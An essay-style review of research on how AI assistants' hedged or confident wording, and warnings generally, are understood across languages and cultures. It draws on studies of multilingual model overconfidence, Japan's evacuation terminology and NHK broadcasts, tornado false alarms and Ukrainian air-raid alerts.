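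A number in the sentence can correct for some of this. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), an experiment with 924 participants, found that ranges in brackets helped people interpret the probability words that American intelligence agencies use. The order of the word and the number also seems to matter. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for European food safety experts, describes an experiment that compared "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)". People tended to connect the phrase with outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it when the word came first, but their answers were spread fairly evenly around the correct one when the number came first. An assistant would probably do better to write "about a 3% chance, which is low" than "unlikely (about 3%)".

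A number may not correct every impression that a probability phrase gives. The University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by UN risk language* (2025) reports a study of more than 4,000 UK residents, which found that the UN climate panel's wording could make people think that scientists disagree or that their predictions are extreme.

### From marked certainty to mistaken reliance

Hedges and strengtheners are harder to match with numbers, because people use them for politeness and emphasis as well as to show how certain they are. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) examines how often models use hedges and strengtheners in different languages and whether people then rely on the answers. The strongest model tested was OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024 and now several generations old.

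The researchers first tested how the models express certainty and doubt. They gave each model 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, along with examples of answers that expressed certainty or doubt. Three raters per language then sorted GPT-4o's phrases into weak, moderate and strong. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases were weak. Strong phrases made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. This broadly matches linguists' findings that people hedge more in Japanese and use more words that strengthen a claim in German and Mandarin.

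The raters' decisions also show why fixed wording is a problem for hedges. Japanese raters classed the phrase for "I think it's X" as weak, while French and German raters classed theirs as moderate. French raters classed *probablement* as moderate, but German raters classed its usual equivalent, *wahrscheinlich*, as weak. Mandarin raters classed *keneng*, the climate panel's word for "likely", as weak, while English raters classed "It is likely X" as moderate. Three raters are very few, and they agreed only moderately, so any single comparison could be wrong. But the result for *keneng* fits what Harris and colleagues found with different people and a different method.

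The shares are less reliable than they look because GPT-4o often left out the marker it was instructed to include, and Rathi and colleagues excluded those answers. It included a marker in 89% of French answers but only 29% of English and 23% of Mandarin ones. The English figure therefore describes less than a third of its English answers, which may not resemble the rest.

They then calculated an overconfidence rate, the share of answers with a strengthener that were wrong. For GPT-4o, this was 11.26% in English and 14.85% in Japanese. Part of the difference reflects knowledge, since the model answered 81% of all questions correctly in English and 77% in Japanese.

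To measure reliance, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of English and French, English and German, and English and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few hedges in it. Each participant saw 30 difficult geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, in English and 30 in the other language. Under each question, they saw only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", so they had to judge it by its wording. They then chose between using the AI's response and looking the answer up later. They chose to use replies with strengtheners (expressions of certainty) 66.34% of the time in English and 78.91% in Japanese.

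Rathi and colleagues then multiplied the two rates to get what they call the overreliance risk:

overreliance risk = P(wrong, given a strengthener) × P(person relies, given a strengthener)

For GPT-4o, this gives

English: 0.1126 × 0.6634 = 0.0747, or 7.47%

Japanese: 0.1485 × 0.7891 = 0.1172, or 11.72%

Of 1,000 answers with strengtheners in each language, people would rely on about 75 wrong ones in English and 117 in Japanese. The risk is therefore 1.57 times as high in Japanese. The model's higher error rate in Japanese contributes more to this ratio (a factor of 1.32) than people's greater reliance on Japanese answers (1.19). If people had relied on Japanese answers only as often as on English ones, the Japanese risk would still have been 9.85%.

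The calculation assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. That is reasonable when they can't see the answer, but in real use they might spot some errors. The calculation also combines error rates from one set of questions with reliance rates from another.

The researchers' conclusion that more hedging in Japanese does not protect Japanese users has a further limitation, because the product covers only answers with strengtheners and does not account for how common they are. In English, 42% of GPT-4o's marked answers had a strengthener, so about 3.1% of all marked answers would be strongly worded, wrong and believed. The Japanese figure would be lower if fewer than about 27% of Japanese marked answers had a strengthener, which is quite possible given that 59% had a hedge. However, the product also leaves out wrong hedged answers that people relied on. These matter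 too, because Japanese hedges put people off less than English ones did.

GPT-4o's error rates are out of date, but the reliance rates may be less so because they describe how people respond to phrases. If a newer model were wrong in 3% of its strongly worded answers in both languages, the risk would fall sharply, to 2.0% in English and 2.4% in Japanese, but it would still be about a fifth higher for Japanese users.

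No one seems to have repeated the bilingual task with a newer model. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) repeats part of the work on the models themselves, with a small newer model, Qwen3-4B. It succeeded on more than 90% of Chinese and Italian stories that called for certainty, but on only 44% of Chinese and 64% of Italian stories that called for doubt. At least one newer model is therefore still overconfident outside English, but the experiment involved no human listeners.

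### How sure an AI sounds in seven languages

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked people how sure an AI sounded. They had GPT-5 mini write answers to factual questions at four levels of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. They chose 80 answers in each language, or 560 in all, and recruited ten native speakers per language to rate them. The raters used two sliders to mark the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to place on its answer being right. The researchers told them to judge only the phrasing, and gave 60 to 90 as an example rating for "I am quite sure the answer is A".

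Because different people gave different intervals, the researchers described each phrase with a curve instead of a single number. They used the Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β, and whose mean is α / (α + β). Suppose one rater gives an interval of 60 to 90 and another gives 50 to 80. For any candidate curve, let pᵢ be the share of its area that lies inside rater i's interval. The researchers chose the α and β that made the sum

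log p₁ + log p₂ + ...

as large as possible. A curve with most of its area between 60 and 80 scores well because it lies largely inside both intervals. A very narrow spike there would score best of all. The width of a fitted curve therefore reflects disagreement between raters more than how vague each of them found the phrase.

Language made the most difference to ratings of the least and most confident answers, accounting for roughly 39% and 36% of the variation, compared with only about 14% for moderate ones. Italian and Hindi speakers heard more confidence in the least confident answers than the other groups did. Japanese speakers heard less confidence in the most confident answers than any other group. This matters in emergencies, when an assistant is most likely to need its strongest words.

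These findings depend on very few people. Terranova and colleagues removed raters who put the lower bound for a highly confident answer below 40%, or the upper bound for an unconfident one above 60%. That left all ten raters in English, French, German and Italian, but only nine in Japanese, eight in Chinese and seven in Hindi. The rule removes people who aren't paying attention, but it would also remove a careful rater who understands the phrases differently. Since the study was trying to measure such differences, the real ones could be larger than those published.

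The differences may also come from the phrases themselves. GPT-5 mini wrote separate answers for each language, so the Japanese answers meant to sound confident may have used weaker phrases. The researchers checked samples by hand in English and Italian. For the other languages, they checked the text by translating it back into English and had an AI review and improve the wording.

Awkward wording can create an apparent difference between languages. In the pilot for *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, which covered English, Bengali, Hindi and a mixture of Hindi and English, Datta and Baitalik (2026) found that an AI judge accepted 95% of correct assertive answers but only 60% of correct hedged ones. After they fixed awkward phrases, particularly in Hindi, the judge accepted nearly all of both. In Terranova and colleagues' study, awkward wording probably does not fully explain why Japanese speakers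 heard a drop in confidence. Raters found the Japanese and French answers less fluent than the English ones, to the same degree, but French speakers did not hear the same drop.

### A tool for turning phrases into probabilities

Terranova and colleagues also used the ratings to build a tool that estimates how much confidence a new phrase conveys. It represents each phrase as a list of numbers, and phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. It then finds the seven rated phrases nearest to the new one and averages their means and spreads, giving more weight to the closest. When they tested it on phrases they had held back, its estimate of the mean was off by 7.5 percentage points on average. Two alternatives they trained for the same job were off by 15 and 18 points.

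A developer could use such a tool to look for a Hindi phrase that conveys about as much confidence as "I'm fairly sure" does in English. This would make the fixed-meaning policy much more practical, since nobody could survey listeners about every sentence an assistant writes. An error of 7.5 points is small compared with the difference between "maybe" and "definitely", but too large for choosing between phrases that convey similar confidence. The ratings also concern quiz answers, and people may interpret the same phrases differently in a health warning. Terranova and colleagues add that the tool may measure similarity in a way that suits English better than other languages.

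They applied the tool to 23 versions of openly available models. When the models gave their confidence as a percentage, it matched their actual accuracy less well than their phrases did, and the models favoured multiples of five. This complicates the case for putting numbers beside words, because a number only helps the listener if the estimate behind it is sound. The climate panel's numbers come from a scientific assessment, but a model can produce "about 85%" without any comparable basis. The models tested were small and medium-sized, and the largest ones may well do better.

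### Why Japanese listeners can hear less certainty and rely more

The two studies of hedges and strengtheners seem to disagree about Japanese. Terranova and colleagues' raters heard less confidence in strongly worded Japanese answers than other groups heard in theirs. But the bilinguals in Rathi and colleagues' experiment were more willing to use an AI's answer in Japanese than in English, whether the answer contained a hedge or a strengthener.

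Both results could be correct, because how sure an AI sounds and whether someone uses its answer are different things. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) similarly distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice. People can even rely more on a source they trust less. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, partly because of social barriers to asking the experts.

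A person uses an answer when it seems likely enough to be right, given the trouble of checking it. Suppose a reply naming the capital of Kiribati conveys 80% confidence in English and 75% in Japanese. A bilingual reader who needs 85% confidence to skip checking in English will look the answer up. If she needs only 70% in Japanese, perhaps because the capital is harder to look up in that language, she will use the Japanese reply without checking, even though it conveys less confidence.

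The extra trouble of checking answers in Japanese may not explain the increase, because it should also have made people rely more on plain Japanese answers, which have no marker. Rathi and colleagues report an increase for answers with markers but don't mention one for plain answers. They suggest instead that Japanese listeners discount hedges because hedging is so common in Japanese. This could also explain their result for strengtheners, since a strong phrase might stand out more in a language where people usually hedge. But if so, Terranova and colleagues' Japanese raters should have heard more confidence in the strongest answers, and they heard less.

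Some of the conflict may come from differences between the samples. One study had nine Japanese raters, and the other had 45 bilinguals who may not be typical of people in Japan. Different models wrote the phrases, and Rathi and colleagues used only five strong ones in each language. Japanese speakers also disagree among themselves. Terranova and colleagues' raters gave intervals that did not overlap for 25% of the Japanese answers, compared with 14% of the English ones. Several of the Japanese disagreements involved double hedges, such as "I can't assert it, but it may be a". Some raters took these to mean almost no confidence and others a low to moderate amount, a difference that an average can hide.

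A developer who looked only at how confident the answers sounded might strengthen the assistant's Japanese wording to match its English. If the bilingual results are right, this could increase reliance on wrong answers in the language where people already rely on them most. Adding hedges everywhere would not solve the problem. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which people accepted fewer of an AI's answers when it hedged, but were no more accurate. For warnings, too little reliance can be as harmful as too much. Someone who delays going to an emergency room so she can check the assistant's advice may lose time she needs.

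## Do cultures differ in how much alarm they expect?

If Japanese listeners discount hedges because they hear so many, they judge each phrase against what they are used to. People may judge warnings the same way, which is why a community's alarm norm matters. But "alarm norm" can mean how directly people word warnings, how often they hear them, or how much risk they think calls for action. These need not go together. For example, a man who yells at his children to get off a low wall may wait a month before seeing a doctor about chest pain.

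Cultures clearly differ in how directly people make requests. The evidence that they differ in how much risk people tolerate is weaker, because most surveys measure worry or trust instead. Japan is an especially useful case because its government and public broadcaster both deliberately changed their warnings.

### How directly people speak

The best-known research on directness is the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, which Shoshana Blum-Kulka and other linguists began in the 1980s. They gave people short written scenes, such as a student asking a flatmate to clean the kitchen, and had them fill in the missing request. They then ranked the requests from direct orders ("Clean up the kitchen") to hints ("The kitchen is a mess"). Argentinian Spanish speakers were the most direct, followed by Hebrew speakers. Australian English speakers were the least direct, with German and Canadian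 French speakers in between. In every group, directness varied with the situation.

These differences may not carry over to warnings. A request usually benefits the speaker, who therefore has a reason to soften it, while a warning benefits the listener. People also tend to drop politeness when danger is close, shouting "Move!" instead of asking "Would you mind moving?" The project also recorded what people wrote but did not measure how urgent it sounded to others. If Hebrew speakers are used to direct orders, a direct order in Hebrew may sound no more urgent than a polite question does in English.

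### How often people hear warnings and when they act

Most of the evidence about warning frequency comes from comparisons within countries. In *Tsunami Evacuation in the 2024 Noto Peninsula Earthquake* (2024), Ishibashi, Yasumoto and colleagues cite research on a 2006 tsunami, when far fewer people evacuated on Japan's Pacific coast than on its Okhotsk coast, where tsunamis are rarer. The researchers blamed earlier false alarms on the Pacific coast, along with the lack of any shaking. Semafor reports that Japan's earthquake alerts remain very popular despite some false alarms, though people can like an alert and still not act on it.

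The largest survey of attitudes to risk is the World Risk Poll, which Gallup carries out for the Lloyd's Register Foundation in more than 100 countries. Gallup asks people how worried they are about serious harm from causes such as severe weather, and whether they or someone they know has suffered it. The answers can show where worry doesn't match experience, but they don't measure how urgent a warning must be before people act. Someone who worries constantly about floods may stay at home because she has nowhere to go, while a calmer neighbour with a car and a sister inland may leave at the first warning.

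A smaller study, *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of Safety Beliefs about Products and Warnings*, looked at warnings more closely. Mont’Alvão and Kim surveyed 128 people in North Carolina and 154 in Rio de Janeiro. Respondents rated how much they agreed with statements about consumer products, and the table gives their ratings on a scale from 0 (definitely do not agree) to 8 (definitely agree).

| Statement | United States | Brazil |
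|---|---|---|
| Most products sold in this country are safe | 4.68 | 3.25 |
| Most products' warnings are complete and accurate | 4.47 | 2.64 |
| I read the warnings on almost everything I buy | 3.84 | 5.92 |
| Companies care more about profit than safety | 5.84 | 6.05 |

The Brazilians were warier of products and said they read more warnings, but they had a lower opinion of them. These findings are hard to reduce to a single Brazilian level of alarm. A developer might make an assistant's Portuguese gentler if they knew only that Brazilians read more warnings, or more forceful if they knew only that Brazilians distrust warnings.

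The Brazilians answered on a five-point scale, and the researchers' conversion turned the lowest possible answer into 0.8 instead of 0. Matching the labels on the two scales would change the first three Brazilian scores to about 2.7, 2.0 and 5.7, so the differences would remain. The samples are a bigger problem. Two-fifths of the Americans were students at one university. Nobody checked what either group read, and the researchers interviewed the Brazilians in places such as malls and train stations, where some may not have wanted to admit that they ignore labels.

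None of this research shows that people in one country take action at a lower level of risk than people in another. To find out, researchers would have to present both groups with the same probability of the same harm and the same options, then compare what they did.

### Japan's two words for evacuation

Until 2021, Japanese municipalities could issue a *hinan kankoku* ("evacuation recommendation") or a *hinan shiji* ("evacuation instruction"). Officials intended people in dangerous areas to leave when the recommendation was issued, and the instruction was for anyone who should have left but hadn't. Both were at level 4 of a five-level scale.

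Many residents misunderstood this. In an online survey after Typhoon Hagibis in 2019, fewer than 20% of people understood both terms, according to the Cabinet Office's *「令和元年台風第19号等を踏まえた避難情報及び広域避難等のあり方について（最終とりまとめ）」の公表について* (2020), a summary of the government's review. The Cabinet Office's *Status of Disaster Management in Japan* reports that 52.2% of respondents in places where the typhoon had caused casualties said they would leave later than they should. About 40% would wait for the instruction, and more than 10% would wait for level 5, which meant that a disaster had already happened.

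The government abolished the recommendation on May 20, 2021. Municipalities now issue the instruction at the point where they used to issue the recommendation, according to the Cabinet Office's *Act for Partial Amendment of the Basic Act on Disaster Management*. People are still told to leave at the same level of danger, but with a stronger word. This is close to a fixed-meaning policy within one language, since officials changed the word because listeners heard less urgency in it than officials intended.

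Some mayors had wanted to keep both steps. In the Cabinet Office's collection of mayors' comments, *避難情報の改善に関する市町村長アンケート回答一覧表*, one argued that two steps were needed to convey that a disaster was getting closer. Another feared that people would stop responding if they heard early calls to evacuate too often. The first objection is partly right, because a municipality that starts with its strongest instruction has less room to escalate. But most people did not know the difference between the two steps, and having both helps only if they do.

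There is little evidence about whether the change worked. In Wakayama City's *行政が発表する避難情報について*, an undated survey of residents, 43.6% knew about the merger and 29.4% did not. Those who don't know may still respond to the stronger word, or they may expect a recommendation to come first. Sato, Kaneko and Imamura (2025), in *What Is the Trigger Information for Appropriate Evacuation Behavior in Heavy Rain*, studied 66 cases of serious damage after the merger. Municipalities had issued the instruction beforehand in more than 80% of river floods but only around 60% of landslides. Where no instruction came beforehand, the stronger word could not help people leave in time. Neither study measured whether more residents now do so.

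### From calm announcements to commands

The public broadcaster NHK changed its tone as well as its words. After the earthquake of March 11, 2011, its announcers called on people to evacuate 21 times in about 30 minutes, according to *災害時の「呼びかけ」をめぐって*, a lecture by Sugai (2023) of NHK's Sapporo station. They used polite requests such as "Please evacuate quickly to safe high ground". Critics later said that NHK sounded too calm.

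It is easy to exaggerate how badly the warnings failed. *東日本大震災以降の放送で使用される津波避難キャスターコメントに関する考察* (Fukumoto, 2023), a study of tsunami announcements, cites a government survey in the three worst-hit prefectures. Of those who saw or heard a tsunami warning, 17% thought they did not need to evacuate. That is a lot of people when a huge tsunami is coming, but most did not dismiss the warning, and nobody can tell how many of the 17% would have listened to a louder voice.

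By November 2011, NHK had told its announcers to use a forceful tone and commands. One announcer said they were meant to sound almost as if they were shouting, so that people would grasp the danger intuitively. Broadcasters had studied coastal towns whose loudspeakers had ordered residents to flee during the March tsunami, some with the blunt command *nigero!* ("run!").

NHK first used the new style in December 2012, when a smaller earthquake led to a tsunami warning. Its announcers told viewers to remember the 2011 disaster. Some survivors complained that the reminder was painful, and NHK promised to reconsider its wording but not its use of strong language, according to the Asahi Shimbun's *NHK to again rethink wording used in tsunami warnings* (2012). Fortune (2016) reported that when another tsunami approached in November 2016, announcers gave up their "usual careful modulation" and sounded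 unsettlingly urgent.

The largest test came on January 1, 2024, when an earthquake struck the Noto Peninsula and Japan issued its first major tsunami warning since 2011. NHK's announcers shouted *Ima sugu nigeru koto!* ("Get away right now!"). The phrase is a command, although it isn't grammatically an imperative. Nakamaru and Nakayama (2024), in *Prompt Report on “A New Approach to Announcements for Saving Lives”*, explain that *koto*, literally "thing", implies a command when it follows a verb. A word-for-word English translation, something like "the thing of getting away right now", would not sound urgent.

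The announcers also mostly said *nigete* ("get away"), where in 2011 many had said *hinan shite* ("evacuate"). *Nigeru* is a native Japanese word, while *hinan* comes from Chinese and sounds more formal. In a national survey the following month, nearly 80% of people thought *nigete* better conveyed imminent danger (Nakajima, 2024, *How the Evacuation Announcement “Imasugu nigeru koto!” (You Must Get Away Right Now!)*). A translator could reasonably use "evacuate" for both words and lose the difference.

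### Did the commands make people leave?

More than 90% of people in Nakajima's survey viewed the announcements positively, although the magazine Friday reported that a few people complained online that they were too frightening. By the time of the survey, everyone knew that the earthquake had been deadly, which probably made the shouting seem more justified. The survey was also national, so most respondents had been in no danger from the tsunami.

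Ishibashi and colleagues surveyed 258 Noto residents and found that about 59% had evacuated because of the 2024 tsunami. In another survey, after a 2007 earthquake there, the figure was only about 20%. We can't confidently credit NHK for the difference, because the 2024 earthquake was much stronger and people had seen what happened in 2011. The researchers also found many of their respondents in evacuation shelters, so the sample can't give a reliable evacuation rate for the whole area.

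Television seems to have played a modest part in people's decisions to evacuate. Of the 153 who left, 70.6% mentioned the strength of the shaking, 26.8% said a family member suggested leaving, and only about 10% to 12% chose each answer about television or phones. About half said they left within five minutes of the earthquake, before the major tsunami warning came at 12 minutes.

*令和６年能登半島地震に関する緊急地震速報および津波警報等の入手・活用状況に関するアンケート調査* (2025), a larger survey by the Japan Meteorological Agency with 1,352 replies from four coastal prefectures, found that 69.6% of those who knew of the tsunami warning had learned of it from television. This does not contradict the finding above, because people can hear a warning on television after the shaking has already convinced them to go. Some of the relatives who said "let's leave" may also have been watching NHK, so the number of people who name television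 as their reason for leaving probably understates its influence. Sugai cites a similar pattern from floods in 2015, when 41% of respondents said friends or family had prompted them to think of evacuating and 6% said calls on television or radio had.

When researchers ask people directly, few say that commands would make them want to evacuate. In *Public Attitudes towards Disaster, Preparedness, and Evacuation Behavior* (2020), Yoshizawa, Nakayama and Kono analysed a national survey by NHK. According to Fukumoto, 67.1% of the 2,437 respondents said they would want to evacuate if an announcer named places near them, 61.4% if the announcer said "please evacuate immediately", and only 11.4% if the announcer used a commanding tone.

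Fukumoto also played a recorded tsunami announcement to 958 people in areas of Wakayama, Kobe and Osaka that a tsunami could flood, and asked them to rate its phrases from 1 to 5. "Please evacuate right now" averaged between 4.12 and 4.18 in the three cities, while a command to hurry and get away averaged between 3.99 and 4.05. Fukumoto reasonably takes this as a sign that new wording isn't always an improvement, but the difference is small and both phrases rated well. Fukumoto read the whole recording in an urgent voice, so the ratings compare wording but not tone of voice, and the best warning may be a polite request spoken urgently.

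People may also be poor judges of what would persuade them to act. Fukumoto cites experimental research in which a more urgent way of speaking encouraged evacuation. Nobody seems to have measured how many people evacuated in 2024 because of the announcers' tone. Nakayama (2025) reports in *NHK BUNKEN FORUM 2025 Urging Evacuation* that NHK's researchers were still discussing how to get people to act on calls to evacuate at a forum in March 2025.

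### Why a change of tone can carry urgency

A shout from an announcer who never shouts gives listeners information beyond the words. How much it gives depends on how often announcers shout when there is little danger. In terms of probability,

odds of danger after the shout = odds before × P(shout, given danger) / P(shout, given no danger).

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance of a large tsunami, or odds of 1 to 9. If announcers shout before 90% of large tsunamis and only 5% of small ones, a shout multiplies the odds by 18, making them 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If announcers also shout before 45% of small tsunamis, a shout only doubles the odds, and the probability rises to 18%. Almost one in four people in Nakajima's survey seem to have had this in mind, since they said NHK could use such expressions again but should not overuse them.

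If Japanese speakers usually word things mildly, an AI assistant that copies them in every message will sound about as mild in an emergency as NHK did in March 2011. Japanese speakers might expect it to break the everyday norm in that situation. A model trained on everyday Japanese could easily make this mistake, because very little of what people write is about emergencies. To sound urgent, it would have to learn how Japanese speakers mark an emergency, for example by choosing *nigete* over *hinan*.

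The user's expectations also depend on the assistant's past answers. Someone who has had fifty mild answers from it will notice a blunt one, whatever her nationality. If it has told her to see a doctor "right away" about every rash, those words will hardly alarm her when she has a dangerous headache.

This reasoning is plausible, but NHK's experience doesn't prove it. NHK changed its voice, words and screens at the same time. By 2016 it was showing "evacuate now" in large, simple characters in a red box (Takebe, *Information as a Human Right*). Any of these changes could have made the warnings more urgent, even without the contrast with earlier broadcasts.

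### Why nationality is a poor guide

Japan's experience is evidence against treating the level of alarm people expect as part of a national character. NHK replaced calm requests with commands within eight months, and most of the public later approved, although a developer who consulted a guide to Japanese manners in 2010 would probably have advised against shouting.

People in one country can also hear the same warning very differently. Fukumoto describes interviews on the coast of Shizuoka in which "remember the 2011 disaster", a phrase meant to frighten people, reassured some residents because it reminded them that their area had escaped damage. In Fukumoto's own survey, women rated "please evacuate right now" 0.25 points higher than men did, about four times the largest gap between cities.

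Some local differences in alarm reflect differences in danger. In the Japan Meteorological Agency's survey, 53.6% of people in Noto who knew of the tsunami warning thought they would be in danger unless they evacuated, compared with 42.2% elsewhere. People in Noto had also felt much more violent shaking. If an assistant made its warnings stronger outside Noto to remove this difference, it would make them less accurate.

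Migrants bring knowledge of the hazards they grew up with, so an assistant can't tell how much someone knows about a hazard from the language they read in. Someone from the coast of Chile may know more about tsunamis than a Japanese neighbour who grew up in the mountains, while a visitor from an inland country may not know to go uphill. Takebe points out that in 2024 NHK told English readers on screen to "EVACUATE!" without telling them where. For a reader new to tsunamis, the words "to high ground" would be more useful than a stronger verb.

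Differences that look like temperament can also come from institutions. Mont'Alvão and Kim note that products that break Brazilian safety law are often on sale there and that many consumers don't know their rights, while Americans have extensive product-liability law. The Brazilians who thought their products less safe may have been right. In Fukumoto's survey, the lowest-rated phrase in all three cities was "tsunami evacuation tower", and none of the cities had such a tower.

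Institutions also affect people's threshold for acting on a warning, because they change what people gain or lose by acting. Going to an emergency room at night costs more for someone without insurance, and leaving home before a flood does less good if the shelter is full. During Typhoon Hagibis, some people gave up on evacuating because of traffic jams on the way to the shelters, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. An assistant that mistook their hesitation for a high national tolerance of risk might have warned them more forcefully, when they needed another route or a safe place nearby.

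## Do frequent or strong warnings stop working?

If an assistant gave commands in every answer, they would lack the contrast that may have made NHK's commands sound urgent, and users might eventually ignore them. Warning fatigue means people respond less to warnings after receiving many, whether or not those warnings were false. It can have several causes, which call for different remedies.

### Distrust, habituation and loss of contrast

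Suppose the woman with the headache has already asked the assistant about a mole and a rash, and both times it told her to see a doctor urgently. If the doctor found nothing wrong, she may distrust its next warning. Psychologists call this loss of trust after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. She may also become habituated, skipping over "see a doctor urgently" because she has read it so often, even if the advice was right every time. And if the assistant uses the same words for the rash and the headache, she can't tell which of them needs a doctor tonight, however much she trusts it.

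More accurate warnings should reduce distrust, but they may do little about habituation. The assistant has to keep its strongest words for the worst dangers so that those warnings stand out from the rest.

Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, Washington, a small city below a dam, where a warning siren had been tested every Wednesday at noon for as long as anyone could remember. When the siren sounded on a Tuesday in July 2020, with a message that the dam had failed, residents jammed the roads. The alarm was false, and seven more false alarms followed over the next four years. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. The false alarms apparently stopped some people from responding, although years of weekly tests had not, probably because residents could tell a test from an alarm by the day and time. This is only one town, however,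 and the director of its senior centre said the first false alarm had left the centre better prepared.

In hospitals and on computers, it is harder to tell whether people are tired of an alarm, distrust it, or both, because an alarm that sounds constantly is usually also wrong most of the time. Repeated false alarms in intensive care units can wear nurses down and put patients at risk, according to Nautilus. In a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, people responded more slowly to an alarm the less often it was right. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) cites research on computer privacy and security warnings that found a similar loss of attention when warnings were repetitive or poorly explained. Warnings that interrupted people more could be effective but were also more disruptive.

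### The dispute over tornado warnings

The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. About three-quarters of its tornado warnings are false alarms, which makes them a good test of the cry-wolf effect.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). Other things being equal, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. The result held when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods. But they counted casualties and did not observe how people responded to warnings, so ignored warnings may not explain the difference. For example,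 some storms may be hard to forecast, and so produce both more false alarms and less useful warnings. A statistical model can only partly correct for such differences.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people soon after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. By the study's estimates, a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering instead of doing nothing.

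People's beliefs about false alarms did not predict what they did. About 65% put the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), although the actual ratio was above 50% in most areas. The actual ratio might still affect people who don't know it, if they learn from experience without being able to put a number on it or copy neighbours who have stopped responding. The link between the ratio and people's behaviour could also be a coincidence, since the 804 people lived in only 17 counties and there were at most 17 ratios to compare. The response rate was 11%, and Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" in interpreting the result.

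In a 2019 survey of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto found no such effect. Nautilus reports that even in areas with many false alarms, people sought shelter at some of the highest rates. They were also very bad at estimating how often warnings were false.

The studies may disagree partly because people and forecasters count false alarms differently. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, 41% described an event that did not happen as predicted, while 35% described a warning given without good reason. If a funnel cloud passes overhead without touching down, the weather service may record a false alarm, but a resident who saw the cloud may take the next warning more seriously. Sarah DeYoung, a disaster researcher, told Nautilus that false alarms have made some communities less vigilant and others hypervigilant. A study that averages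 over both kinds of community could show no effect.

A small change in behaviour can also have a large effect on casualties. Suppose a tornado kills only people who fail to shelter. If false alarms reduce the share who shelter from 80% to 75%, the share who don't rises from 20% to 25%, and deaths rise by a quarter. That increase in deaths is within Simmons and Sutter's range, but a survey could easily miss the five-point drop in sheltering. So false alarms probably do some harm, even though most people keep responding.

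That doesn't mean forecasters should issue fewer warnings. Simmons and Sutter found that longer notice of a tornado mattered about as much as fewer false alarms. They concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms, or by accepting more false alarms to miss fewer tornadoes.

### Fewer false alarms and more misses

In an experiment, researchers can change the false alarm ratio and keep everything else the same. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which University of Washington students managed an imaginary town's roads over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was cheaper on average when the chance of freezing was above 20%. A computer aid advised the students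 whether to salt, and the researchers gave different groups aids with different thresholds for recommending salt.

| Aid recommends salting at a freezing chance of | Recommendations to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 1.05 |
| 20% or more | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 1.16 |
| 30% or more | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 1.17 |
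| 40% or more | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1 means that students' decisions matched the advice no more often than those of students who never saw it. Students complied most at the two middle thresholds, where 64% and 60% of the recommendations were false, and compliance did not differ significantly between the two. At the highest threshold, the aid gave the fewest false alarms but had no influence on decisions, even though these students trusted the forecasts at least as much as the other groups did, by their own ratings. The aid had failed to recommend salting on 11 of the 18 freezing nights, so students had good reason to overrule it when it recommended against salting.

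An assistant that rarely warns could lose its influence in the same way. If it tells someone that a symptom is nothing to worry about and she ends up in hospital, she may stop acting on its reassurances. In an online experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, described in Nautilus, people who received forecasts that often missed extreme seasons stopped trusting forecasts of safety and spent more on protection, whether or not the forecast warned them.

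LeClerc and Joslyn also showed some students the chance of freezing alongside the advice, and these students complied more and made better decisions. At the 20% threshold, compliance was 1.20 with the probability and 1.11 without it. One likely reason is that a bare recommendation to salt looks like a mistake after a mild night, while "a 25% chance of freezing" does not. Similarly, a clear scan does not make a warning of a 3% chance of a tumour wrong. The students risked only a small cash prize, so people in real danger may respond differently, but the result is another reason to put numbers beside words.

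### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

Real wartime alerts are a much better test of repetition. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, tracked the movement of 17 million mobile devices during more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. The devices belonged to about 60% of Ukraine's connected population. In the first months, people moved quickly after an alert, but from July to September they moved much less.

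The researchers tested whether people had found other ways of staying safe. If more people were sheltering underground nearby, their phones should have dropped in altitude after an alert. The phones did drop in the early months, but the drop later shrank to roughly zero. The researchers also tested whether people were sheltering at home behind two walls, as the government advised. The response fell by almost the same amount among people who were at least 100 metres from home throughout the alert.

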